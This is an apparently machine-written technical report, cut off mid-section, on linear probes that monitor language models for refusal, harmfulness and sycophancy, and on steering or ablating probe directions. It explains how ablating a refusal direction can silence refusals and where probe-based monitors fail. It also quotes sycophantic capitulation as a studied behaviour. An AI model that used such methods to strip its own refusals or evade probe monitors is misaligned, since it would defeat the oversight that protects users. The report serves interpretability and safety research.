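# Linear probes as safety monitors for refusal and sycophancy, and whether ablating a probe's direction silences the behaviour

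## What a linear probe reads, and how a direction is steered or removed

A linear probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing text to predict some property, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model is about to refuse it. The model computes those numbers anyway, so a probe adds little more than one weighted sum per input. Developers can use a probe as a monitor that flags, escalates or stops a response. Training a probe also yields a direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers can push the model along that direction, or delete the direction while the model runs, and see how the behaviour changes.

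### Activations and the residual stream

The standard language model is a transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds one vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries.

A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step for layer ℓ as

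h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms each token's vector separately. Every layer reads the residual stream, which is a running sum, and adds its own output to it. An edit to the stream at one layer therefore carries forward to all later layers, but a later layer can add back what the edit removed.

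Probing relies on the idea that a model represents at least some concepts as directions in its activation space. A direction is a unit vector r, and the dot product r·x is a single number, the component of an activation x along r. Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples.

A probe's direction also depends on which tokens the researcher takes activations from. A chat model receives the user's words inside a template, so a few formatting tokens follow the last word of the instruction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares the last token of the instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. Activations at the end of the prompt cluster by whether the model goes on to accept or refuse the request, so harmful requests that it accepts sit among the harmless ones it accepts. Activations at the end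 of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful. The direction can depend on the method even for a single concept. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a direction computed from the last token is nearly perpendicular to one computed from the maximum over tokens at the same layer, and that deleting the first leaves the second almost intact.

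### From labelled prompts to a score and a threshold

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a probe for harmful requests in a typical way. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. For example, "kill" appears in both a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. For each prompt, Tsatsos recorded the residual stream after a given layer and averaged it over the last eight tokens, then standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with large values would not dominate. A logistic regression then learned one weight per coordinate. Tsatsos chose the layer by comparing probes from every layer on groups of training prompts held out from the fit, and tested the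 final probe on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data.

Researchers usually get a direction from such data in one of two ways. The difference-in-means direction runs from the average activation of examples without the feature, μ₋, to the average of examples with it, μ₊:

r = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The logistic-regression direction comes from the trained classifier, which models the probability of a positive label as

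p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training chooses the weights w and the offset b that make the true labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights, and the direction is r = w / ‖w‖. If the probe was trained on standardised activations, dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate converts w back to the units of the residual stream. This conversion has to come before r is computed and subtracted there. Difference in means uses only the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression also responds to how the examples scatter around those centres, so the two methods can give different directions on the same data.

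The probe's score is w·x + b, or r·x for a difference-in-means direction. The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two refused prompts score 3 and 1 and two answered prompts score 2 and 0, three of the four refused-answered pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Near 1.0, AUROC rises only slightly as the two groups' scores move further apart. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is 0.92 when the centres are two standard deviations apart and 0.98 when they are three apart.

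Tsatsos's probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest across four models, while the best classifier that used only the text of the prompts scored 0.73. This gap is evidence that the probes detected more than vocabulary, though it shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. Such comparisons are meant to check for confounds, which are properties, such as topic or prompt style, that vary with the label and that a probe may detect instead.

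A monitor also needs a threshold, which AUROC does not provide. Logistic regression has a default threshold at a score of zero, where the estimated probability is one half. Tsatsos also tried the threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. A classifier with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that a monitor with heavy traffic needs. *Harmful Intent* cites a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught 30% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1% on benign ones.

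### Refusal, harmfulness and sycophancy

A model refuses when it declines to do what the user asked. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user asks Llama-3 8B Instruct for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. The model replies that it cannot create content that defames anyone, and offers help with something else.

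A simple way to score refusal is to search the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked this method against human annotators on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses it flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals in the sample, mostly those in indirect language. On responses to XSTest prompts, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found better agreement with people, at 90.0% for phrase matching and 96.3% for WildGuard, a model trained to judge responses. In ablation experiments, an edit that only changed the wording of refusals would register as a success under phrase matching. A response without a stock phrase may also be gibberish rather than compliance. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a safety score, using a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether each response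 contained harmful content.

Harmfulness, unlike refusal, is a property of content, and either a request or a response can be harmful. The label usually comes from the dataset for requests and from a judge model for responses. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harmful request that received a safe response. A user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model replied that it couldn't fulfil the request. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests correctly gave the prompt a score of 0.998, while another, trained on whether the response turned out unsafe, correctly gave it 0.069. A developer who wants to predict what the model will do needs the second kind of probe, which can work before the model starts responding. On Llama, the paper's version separated safe from unsafe outcomes with an AUROC of 0.973 when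 tested only on harmful requests.

Sycophancy is agreement with or flattery of a user at the expense of accuracy. Its most measurable form is capitulation, in which a model drops a correct answer after the user objects. In an example from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 names China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user says that doesn't seem right and asks whether it is sure, GPT-4 apologises and switches to India. The paper scores the apology and the switch separately, which is sensible because a model can apologise for a correct answer and still repeat it.

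*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the switch into a rate. With v₁ and v₂ for the model's verdicts before and after a false objection, and y for the truth,

sycophantic capitulation rate = (number of trials with v₁ = y and v₂ ≠ y) / (all trials)

The denominator includes trials that began with a wrong answer, so a model that is often wrong at the start cannot score high, even if it gives way easily. Models also change their answers without any pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) planted verdicts in a conversation and followed them with a neutral remark from the user. At the end of its first pretraining stage, the open model OLMo-3 7B abandoned the planted verdict with an average probability of 0.46. Only the excess over that baseline counts as a response to the user's objection.

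Other sycophancy tests measure different behaviours. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the same models for three, using language models as judges: dropping correct answers under rebuttal, echoing the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image in personal advice. The finished version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model, scored 43%, 92% and 75%. Because these scores differ so much, a probe trained on opinion-echoing may not detect capitulation well. Sycophancy labels are also noisier than labels for harmful content. In Li and colleagues' tests, average agreement among three judge models was 0.83 for jailbreak attempts and 0.44 for sycophantic pressure, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

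### Detecting, steering and silencing

Once a researcher has a unit direction r, there are three things to do with it.

| Use | Operation | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | read r·x | AUROC on new examples |
| Steer | x' = x + a·r | the behaviour becomes more or less frequent as a changes |
| Silence | x' = x − r(r·x) | the behaviour becomes less frequent |

Detection does not change the model. Steering adds a positive or negative multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs. Directional ablation, the operation in the last row, removes the activation's component along r by projection. The aim is silencing, a drop in the behaviour itself, but ablation does not guarantee it.

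A model with only two numbers per activation is enough to show the arithmetic. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let a prompt that the model refuses produce x = (2, 1). The probe reads

r·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

Steering with a = −3 gives (2, 1) − (1.8, 2.4) = (0.2, −1.4), and the reading falls by 3, to −1. Ablation subtracts 2r, which is (1.2, 1.6), and leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation moves each by the amount needed to bring its reading to zero.

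A second prompt, which the model answers, has activation (−1, −0.5) and a reading of −1. Ablation changes the activation to (−0.4, 0.3), which also reads zero, so the old probe can no longer distinguish the two prompts. But a new probe along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) reads 1 for the refused prompt and −0.5 for the answered one. The ablated activations still contain information that distinguishes the prompts, and later layers of the model may be able to use it too.

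Arditi and colleagues steer at a single layer, across all token positions. They ablate at every layer and position, both before and after each MLP, so that no later layer can restore the component along r.

### Why passing one test does not imply passing the other

Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Steering is a looser test of sufficiency because the rest of the model stays active. Arditi and colleagues asked Gemma 7B IT, a Google model, for three benefits of yoga and added the refusal direction, r, to its activations. The model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous, so a large enough component along r can evidently produce a refusal. This test does not show whether ordinary refusals of harmful requests depend on that component.

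*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to explain the gap between sufficiency and necessity. If a model refuses when either of two internal signals, A or B, is present, adding A to a harmless prompt causes a refusal, so A passes the sufficiency test. But removing A from a harmful prompt that carries both signals changes nothing, because B is still there, so A fails the necessity test. If the model refuses only when A and B occur together, A is necessary but not sufficient, because removing it stops the refusal but adding it to a prompt without B has no effect.

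Real models contain either-or arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that do little until a researcher disables the main one, then compensate for part of the lost effect, a form of self-repair. In one study they cite, the backups restored about 70% of it. Steering can also mislead, because a strong push may change the behaviour through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

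Ablation tests necessity only if it makes the information unavailable to the model, which the two-number example shows it can fail to do. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after a projection does not establish that the model ignores the information. A drop in the behaviour also needs checking, because the projection may have damaged other concepts that share the direction. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues report that one direction passes both the steering and ablation tests in each of 13 open chat models.

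This report examines how far that result extends to sycophancy and to directions found by other methods, by looking at whether ablating the direction of a probe that predicts a behaviour well also stops the behaviour. If the behaviour persists, the probe may have been detecting a confound, or the model may have had another way to produce the behaviour, and these explanations lead to different conclusions about the probe.

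## Theory: why a direction that predicts a behaviour may not drive it

Training fits a probe to separate two groups of activations, without using any information about how later layers process them. The direction that best separates the groups can therefore differ from the one that changes the model's behaviour. How much the two differ depends on how the activations scatter around the group means.

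### The best linear probe

Let d = μ₊ − μ₋ be the gap between the mean activations of two classes, such as prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers. Suppose that both classes scatter around their means in the same way, with covariance matrix S. The diagonal of S holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries describe how pairs of coordinates vary together. A probe with weights w separates the class means by w·d, and its scores within each class have variance wᵀSw. A good probe makes the separation large relative to the spread, so it maximises

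(w·d)² / (wᵀSw)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives Sw ∝ d, and therefore

w ∝ S⁻¹d

This is the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that no other score has a higher AUROC if both classes follow multivariate normal distributions. With enough such data, logistic regression finds the same direction.

The probe's direction matches the difference-in-means direction only if S⁻¹d is a multiple of d. This happens when the variance is equal in all directions, or when d is an eigenvector of S, which means that scatter along d is uncorrelated with scatter in every perpendicular direction. A language model's activations have thousands of correlated coordinates, so they are unlikely to meet either condition exactly.

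As an illustration, take activations with two coordinates, each with variance 1, a correlation of 0.8 between them, and d = (1, 0). The classes differ only on coordinate 1. The best probe is

S⁻¹d = (1, −0.8) / 0.36 ∝ (1, −0.8)

The probe puts a large negative weight on coordinate 2, whose mean is the same in both classes. Coordinate 2 shares most of its random variation with coordinate 1, so subtracting 0.8 times coordinate 2 from coordinate 1 cancels noise. If the variation is normally distributed, this raises the AUROC from 0.76 with coordinate 1 alone to 0.88.

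Now suppose that later layers read only coordinate 1 when they settle whether the model refuses. The probe's unit direction is r = (1, −0.8)/√1.64, and projecting it out leaves a gap of

d − r(r·d) = (1, 0) − (1, −0.8)/1.64 = (0.39, 0.49)

So 39% of the gap remains on the only coordinate the model uses, and coordinate 2 now has a gap where it had none. A new probe would still reach an AUROC of 0.63. The model could keep refusing many harmful prompts after the ablation, even though its refusals depend entirely on the feature the probe detected.

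More generally, if r makes an angle θ with d, ablating r leaves a fraction 1 − cos²θ of the gap along d. The effect on behaviour also depends on what the later layers read. If they computed x₁ − 0.8x₂, cancelling noise as the probe does, ablating the probe's direction would remove everything they read. The probe's accuracy is the same whether the later layers read this combination or read along d, so it can't show which they do.

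### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and took the weights as a map of where a mental process happens. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish filters from activation patterns in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A classifier's weights are a filter, which specifies how to combine the measurements to extract a signal, while an activation pattern specifies how strongly that signal appears in each measurement.

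In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0) because the signal appears only in the first channel. A surgeon who located a brain function by its filter weights could cut tissue unrelated to that function. In another example, the optimal classifier weights a channel with no information about the class twice as heavily as the informative one. This raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92.

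Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data turns it into a pattern. In the two-coordinate illustration,

S(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0) ∝ d

The best linear probe's pattern is thus the difference in means, as Sadeghi and Becker derive for language-model activations. A researcher can recover this pattern from a trained probe and the covariance of the activations.

Filters and patterns change differently when the units change. Doubling every value of a coordinate doubles the gap on it, but a probe then needs half the weight there to give the same scores. A steering direction is a displacement, so its value on that coordinate doubles too. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use different maps to carry probes and steering directions from one model to another. The probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC. The mean difference kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of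 12 pairs of models, although nine pairs were inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

Using the pattern instead of the filter undoes the noise cancellation but does not remove confounds. The difference in means, d, has a component for every property that differs on average between the two classes. If the harmful prompts are longer than the harmless ones, d includes length even if length does not affect refusal. Measuring the cosine between directions for different labels can reveal this overlap, as in studies covered in later sections.

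### Penalties and low-variance directions

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which activations vary little. In a finite sample it also magnifies accidents. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse probes that predict a continuous quantity by least squares, with a penalty λ on large weights. They split the activations into principal components, perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. On a component v, a probe trained on n examples has weight

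w = cov(v, target) / (σᵥ² + λ/n)

where σᵥ² is the variance along v. Even when a component has no real relation to the target, its covariance in a sample is rarely zero. It is typically about σᵥσ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the target. Without a penalty, the resulting weight is about σ/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as σᵥ shrinks. A direction with a hundredth of the spread gets a hundred times the accidental weight. The penalty stops this by keeping the divisor above λ/n.

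Emneby and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7B to predict the birth year of 8,000 named people. They replaced the component of one person's activation along a probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. The unpenalised probe fitted the data best, but swapping along its direction left a mean squared error of 13.7 decades², the same as with no intervention. A penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained directly on the outcome of such swaps reduced it to 6.4. The penalised probe's direction was within 26° of this trained direction, compared with 85° for the unpenalised probe's.

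Testing on new data does not reliably expose the problem. It did for the unpenalised Llama probe, whose error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out people. But in a small transformer trained on a synthetic task, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out cases about ten times more accurately than the penalised one, and intervening on its direction still had almost no effect on the output. The theory covers regression probes, not the logistic probes that most safety work uses. Emneby and colleagues also chose the penalty by its effect in interventions, so a penalty tuned for accuracy, as is usual, may not work as well.

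Increasing the penalty turns the probe towards the covariance between activations and target, which for a two-class label is parallel to d. Sadeghi and Becker studied directions ranging from close to S⁻¹d to d in three chat models. They probed for truthfulness and sentiment along each direction and steered along it, keeping the disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text fixed so that no direction could do better just by being applied more strongly. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to d than the best direction for probing. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger steering effect than d, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and steering texts matched.

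The two directions are sometimes nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic-regression and difference-in-means directions across layers. For compassion, the mean cosine between them was 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 and 0.80. By the formula above, ablating the logistic direction would leave about 2% of the mean gap at a cosine of 0.99, but 36% at 0.80. The paper attributes the 0.80 to overlap between the two classes, because rotating the classifier's boundary then improves its accuracy. If that explanation holds in general, the choice of method matters most for concepts that are hard to separate.

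In the extreme case, a probe's direction may have no special effect on behaviour. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a logistic probe that detects whether an error propagates through a model's written reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction changed error rates no more than steering along random directions. Neither had a meaningful effect, so it is also possible that the steering was too weak to change anything.

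### What linear erasure requires

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear probe for a feature can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if, and only if, all of the feature's classes have the same mean activation. The result covers every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises.

Equal means are enough because the average score of any probe w·x + b in a class depends only on the class mean. If the means are equal, every class has the same average score. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average score (Jensen's inequality), so replacing the probe with a constant equal to that score never increases the expected loss.

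If the two class means differ, a logistic regression probe can always achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. With zero weights w and a suitable offset, the probe predicts the share of positive examples, π, for every input. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to w is then −π(1 − π)d, so if d is not zero, a small step along d lowers the loss.

For directional ablation, applying the theorem means checking whether the difference in class means, d, becomes zero. Projecting out a unit vector r turns d into d − r(r·d), which is zero only if r is parallel to d. So projecting out the exact difference in means linearly erases a two-class feature, but projecting out a logistic-regression direction does not, unless it is parallel to d.

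Belrose and colleagues compared the approaches on part-of-speech tags in BERT, an older language model. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier, projects out its directions, trains another, and repeats. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one. Equalising the class means removed only 17 dimensions, the most that the differences between 18 class means can span.

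Their own method, LEACE, equalises the means with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. For two classes the formula reduces to

x' = x − d · (w·(x − μ)) / (w·d), with w ∝ S⁻¹d

where μ is the overall mean. LEACE measures with the filter and subtracts along the pattern. In the two-coordinate illustration with equal-sized classes, it replaces coordinate 1 with the best prediction of it from coordinate 2. Its mean squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for setting coordinate 1 to its overall mean.

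When Belrose and colleagues used the smaller edit to erase part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An orthogonal projection that also equalises the class means, which for two classes is the same as projecting out d, raised the loss to 3.24. Erasing random directions had no visible effect. A researcher who used only the orthogonal projection would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

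The guarantee holds only for the layer and the data on which the researcher computed the means, and new prompts may have a slightly different gap. It also doesn't cover nonlinear readers, such as the later layers of a transformer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can keep some ranking power, because AUROC is not a convex loss. For example, if four harmless prompts score −1, −1, −1 and 3, and every harmful prompt scores 0, both means are 0 but the AUROC is 0.75. Refit experiments, which the next section describes, therefore need to measure chance carefully.

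### When a classifier's direction includes other features

A probe for a concept can also rely on other features, even when the concept is easy to isolate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, using a setting as favourable to the probe as possible. Some coordinates carry only the concept, others carry only another task's features, and the concept coordinates alone predict the concept's label perfectly, so a probe cannot gain accuracy by using the task features.

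A probe may use task features even when it could classify its training examples perfectly without them. A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If a task feature happens to match the concept's label on those examples, tilting the boundary towards that feature increases the margin, so the trained probe gives the feature a nonzero weight. Logistic regression with little or no penalty tends to the same solution on perfectly separable data, and a few hundred prompts in 4,096 dimensions are almost always separable.

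Projecting out the tilted direction then mixes the two sets of features. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that predicts a person's profession without using gender. After one projection along a tilted gender direction, two people with the same profession can fall on opposite sides of the classifier's boundary because their genders differ. Further projections cannot undo the mixing, and enough of them can destroy all the information in the representation.

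The experiments used classifiers trained on examples in which the concept never varied, so that they would not learn to use it. Removing the concept should therefore not have affected them. But repeated projection reduced the accuracy of a classifier on synthetic text to 50%, the same as guessing. It did the same to a classifier for contradictions between sentences whenever the concept, the presence of negation words, correlated with the label. Stopping early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic text, with concept and task labels agreeing on 80% of examples, accuracy first dropped at the 27th iteration, and by then changing the concept in the input moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%.

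In these results, performance collapses after ablation although the classifier never used the feature, so a drop in performance does not prove dependence. This is the opposite of the error in the two-coordinate illustration, where a behaviour can survive ablation although the model depends on the feature. The collapse took many rounds of projection in encoders much smaller than current chat models, and removing one direction out of thousands should do far less damage. Projecting out the difference in means avoids the maximum-margin problem, but it still removes any task feature that correlates with the label.

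### Where ablation puts the activations

Erasing a feature makes the class means coincide, but the behaviour also depends on the point where they meet. A second illustration shows how this can defeat an ablation. Let harmless prompts have mean activation (2, −3) and harmful prompts (3, 0), and let the model refuse when coordinate 1 exceeds 2.5. It refuses the average harmful prompt and answers the average harmless one. The gap is d = (1, 3), with squared length 10, and projecting it out gives

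harmless: (2, −3) − (−0.7)(1, 3) = (2.7, −0.9)

harmful: (3, 0) − 0.3(1, 3) = (2.7, −0.9)

The means now coincide, so no linear probe can find the feature. Since 2.7 exceeds 2.5, the model refuses everything, even though it no longer detects harm. An experimenter who tested only harmful prompts would see refusal persist and might wrongly conclude that the model had another way to detect harm. Testing harmless prompts as well would show that the model refuses those too.

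Projection sets the component along r to zero, and zero has no special meaning. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object on these grounds to treating zero as the absence of a behaviour, since typical activations can lie far from the origin. They measure the component from a reference point x₀ instead, so that removing a feature becomes

x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·x₀)

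The added term is the same for every prompt, so it restores no information about the class, and every choice of reference erases the feature equally well. But the choice affects whether the model refuses. In the illustration, using the harmless mean puts both classes at (2, −3), and the model answers. Using the harmful mean puts both at (3, 0), and it refuses. Using the overall mean, as LEACE does, puts both at (2.5, −1.5), which is on the threshold, so with symmetric scatter the model would refuse about half the prompts in each class.

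Marshall and colleagues tested the account on ten open models, using a language model to judge refusals. Setting the component relative to the harmless mean controlled refusal more consistently across harmful and harmless prompts than adding a fixed vector did. The correction helped most clearly in RWKV v5, a recurrent model that produced gibberish under plain ablation but coherent text with the reference term. In the 13 chat models where Arditi and colleagues silenced refusal by plain ablation, zero presumably lay on the answering side of the boundary and close enough to normal activations.

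Control was still imperfect, and early trials with LEACE did not improve it and often made it worse. The paper suggests that the steering vectors may be flawed or that ablation may not fully erase the information. An affine correction sets the position of the activations along one direction, but it cannot help if refusal depends on several directions.

### Why observed activations do not determine an intervention's effect

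Better statistics on natural prompts cannot show whether a direction that predicts a behaviour also causes it, because an intervention can produce activations that no natural prompt produces. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) make this precise in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a learned set of thousands. Researchers often rank features by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour, then steer or ablate the top-ranked ones.

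The model's output, such as the log-probability of an answer, is a function F(x) of the activation x. Suppose we add to F a linear term that depends only on directions in which the observed activations do not vary. The new function agrees with F on every observed prompt, so every correlation, class mean and probe weight stays the same. But an edit along one of those directions can now have any effect, positive or negative, depending on the term added. In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, whose activations vary in at most 10 dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions.

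Someone with access to the model can compute the missing information, because the gradient ∇F(x) measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each coordinate. For an edit Δ(x), the average first-order effect is

α = E[Δ(x)·∇F(x)]

For directional ablation, Δ(x) = −r(r·x), which gives

α = −E[(r·x)(r·∇F(x))]

The component r·x may predict the output very well, but ablating r has no first-order effect if the output is insensitive to movement along r.

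A probe offers its own prediction, ρ, which is its regression slope multiplied by the average size of the edit. Guo and colleagues show that the error of this prediction splits exactly into three parts:

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual arises when the output curves in a way that makes the slope fitted across prompts differ from the average local slope. The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's score is correlated with coordinates that the edit doesn't change. For example, if two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on coordinate 2, a probe on coordinate 1 predicts the output perfectly, but changing coordinate 1 has no effect. The edit–gradient covariance arises because ablation changes some prompts more than others, and the model may be unusually sensitive on the prompts that change most. This term is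 zero for steering, which makes the same change on every prompt.

The paper measures the gap in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as recalling capitals and doing arithmetic. For features selected by a statistical importance test, the true first-order effect of steering was typically 3% to 5% of the probe's slope. When ablating a single feature caused a change, the gradient correctly predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases. The probe was correct in only 17% to 35%, counting a prediction of no change as an error.

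The probe failed partly because it read only the last token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted almost no effect for about a third of the selected features, although the gradient showed an effect. Most of these features were never active at the last token. The same mismatch can arise when a refusal probe reads one token but the ablation edits every token.

Gradients describe the effect of small changes, and the approximation failed for most features at five times their largest observed activation. The experiments did not include refusal or sycophancy. But computing α takes only one backward pass per prompt, so a researcher can check whether the output is sensitive to a probe's direction before running a full ablation.

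## Tests of the method: what an ablation must remove before it shows necessity

Researchers have checked whether ablations remove the information they target and leave most other information in place. They have done this mainly for grammar, simple facts and artificial puzzles, where they can label the information exactly.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse it became at its normal task, predicting words. Linear probes on BERT's last layer could read six properties of each word, including its part of speech and whether it begins a phrase. Elazar and colleagues erased one property at a time, passed the edited activations to BERT's output layer and recorded how often it still predicted the right word.

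The researchers erased each property with INLP, the method from *Null It Out* (2020), which alternates between training a linear classifier and projecting out the components it uses. With two classes, each round ablates the direction of the classifier's weight vector. The rounds continue until a new classifier does little better than always guessing the most common class. One round is rarely enough, because information about a property is often spread across several directions. Multiplying the projections gives a single matrix that researchers can apply to new activations.

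INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase the grammatical relation between words (the dependency label). A loss of that size would damage any model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In this experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
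|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure, though six points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The phrase result applies only to the last layer. When BERT could not see the word, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers.

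Another control tests whether the erasure removed other information. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so erasing the dependency labels had removed more than those labels.

Later layers could also rebuild what an erasure had removed. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase coarse part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, probes on the layers above it lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers apparently recovered the property from information that INLP had left, since INLP removes only what a linear classifier can detect.

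### Fewer and better-aimed projections

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced INLP's trained classifiers with class means. In an experiment on gender in word representations, a single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with this approach. For each class, mean projection removes the direction that runs from the average of all other examples to the average of that class. It removed 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties, while INLP removed 779, 765 and 240. The table gives word accuracy after each erasure, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

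| Property | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, random removal did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results are no evidence that BERT used those properties. The targeted methods do provide such evidence, but the effect is much smaller. Removing dependency labels with these methods lowered BERT's accuracy by 7 to 15 points, rather than the 85 points INLP had suggested. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP.

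For a two-class label such as refused or answered, mean projection is directional ablation along the difference in means. A few extreme examples can shift a class mean and make the projection remove the wrong direction.

### The refit check

Many studies ablate only the direction of the probe they trained, in a single round. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether this removes the information, using three puzzles:

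- Parity: the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd.
- Permutation: the model reads a series of rearrangements of three objects and reports the resulting order, one of six.
- Brackets: the model reads a string of brackets and reports how many are open.

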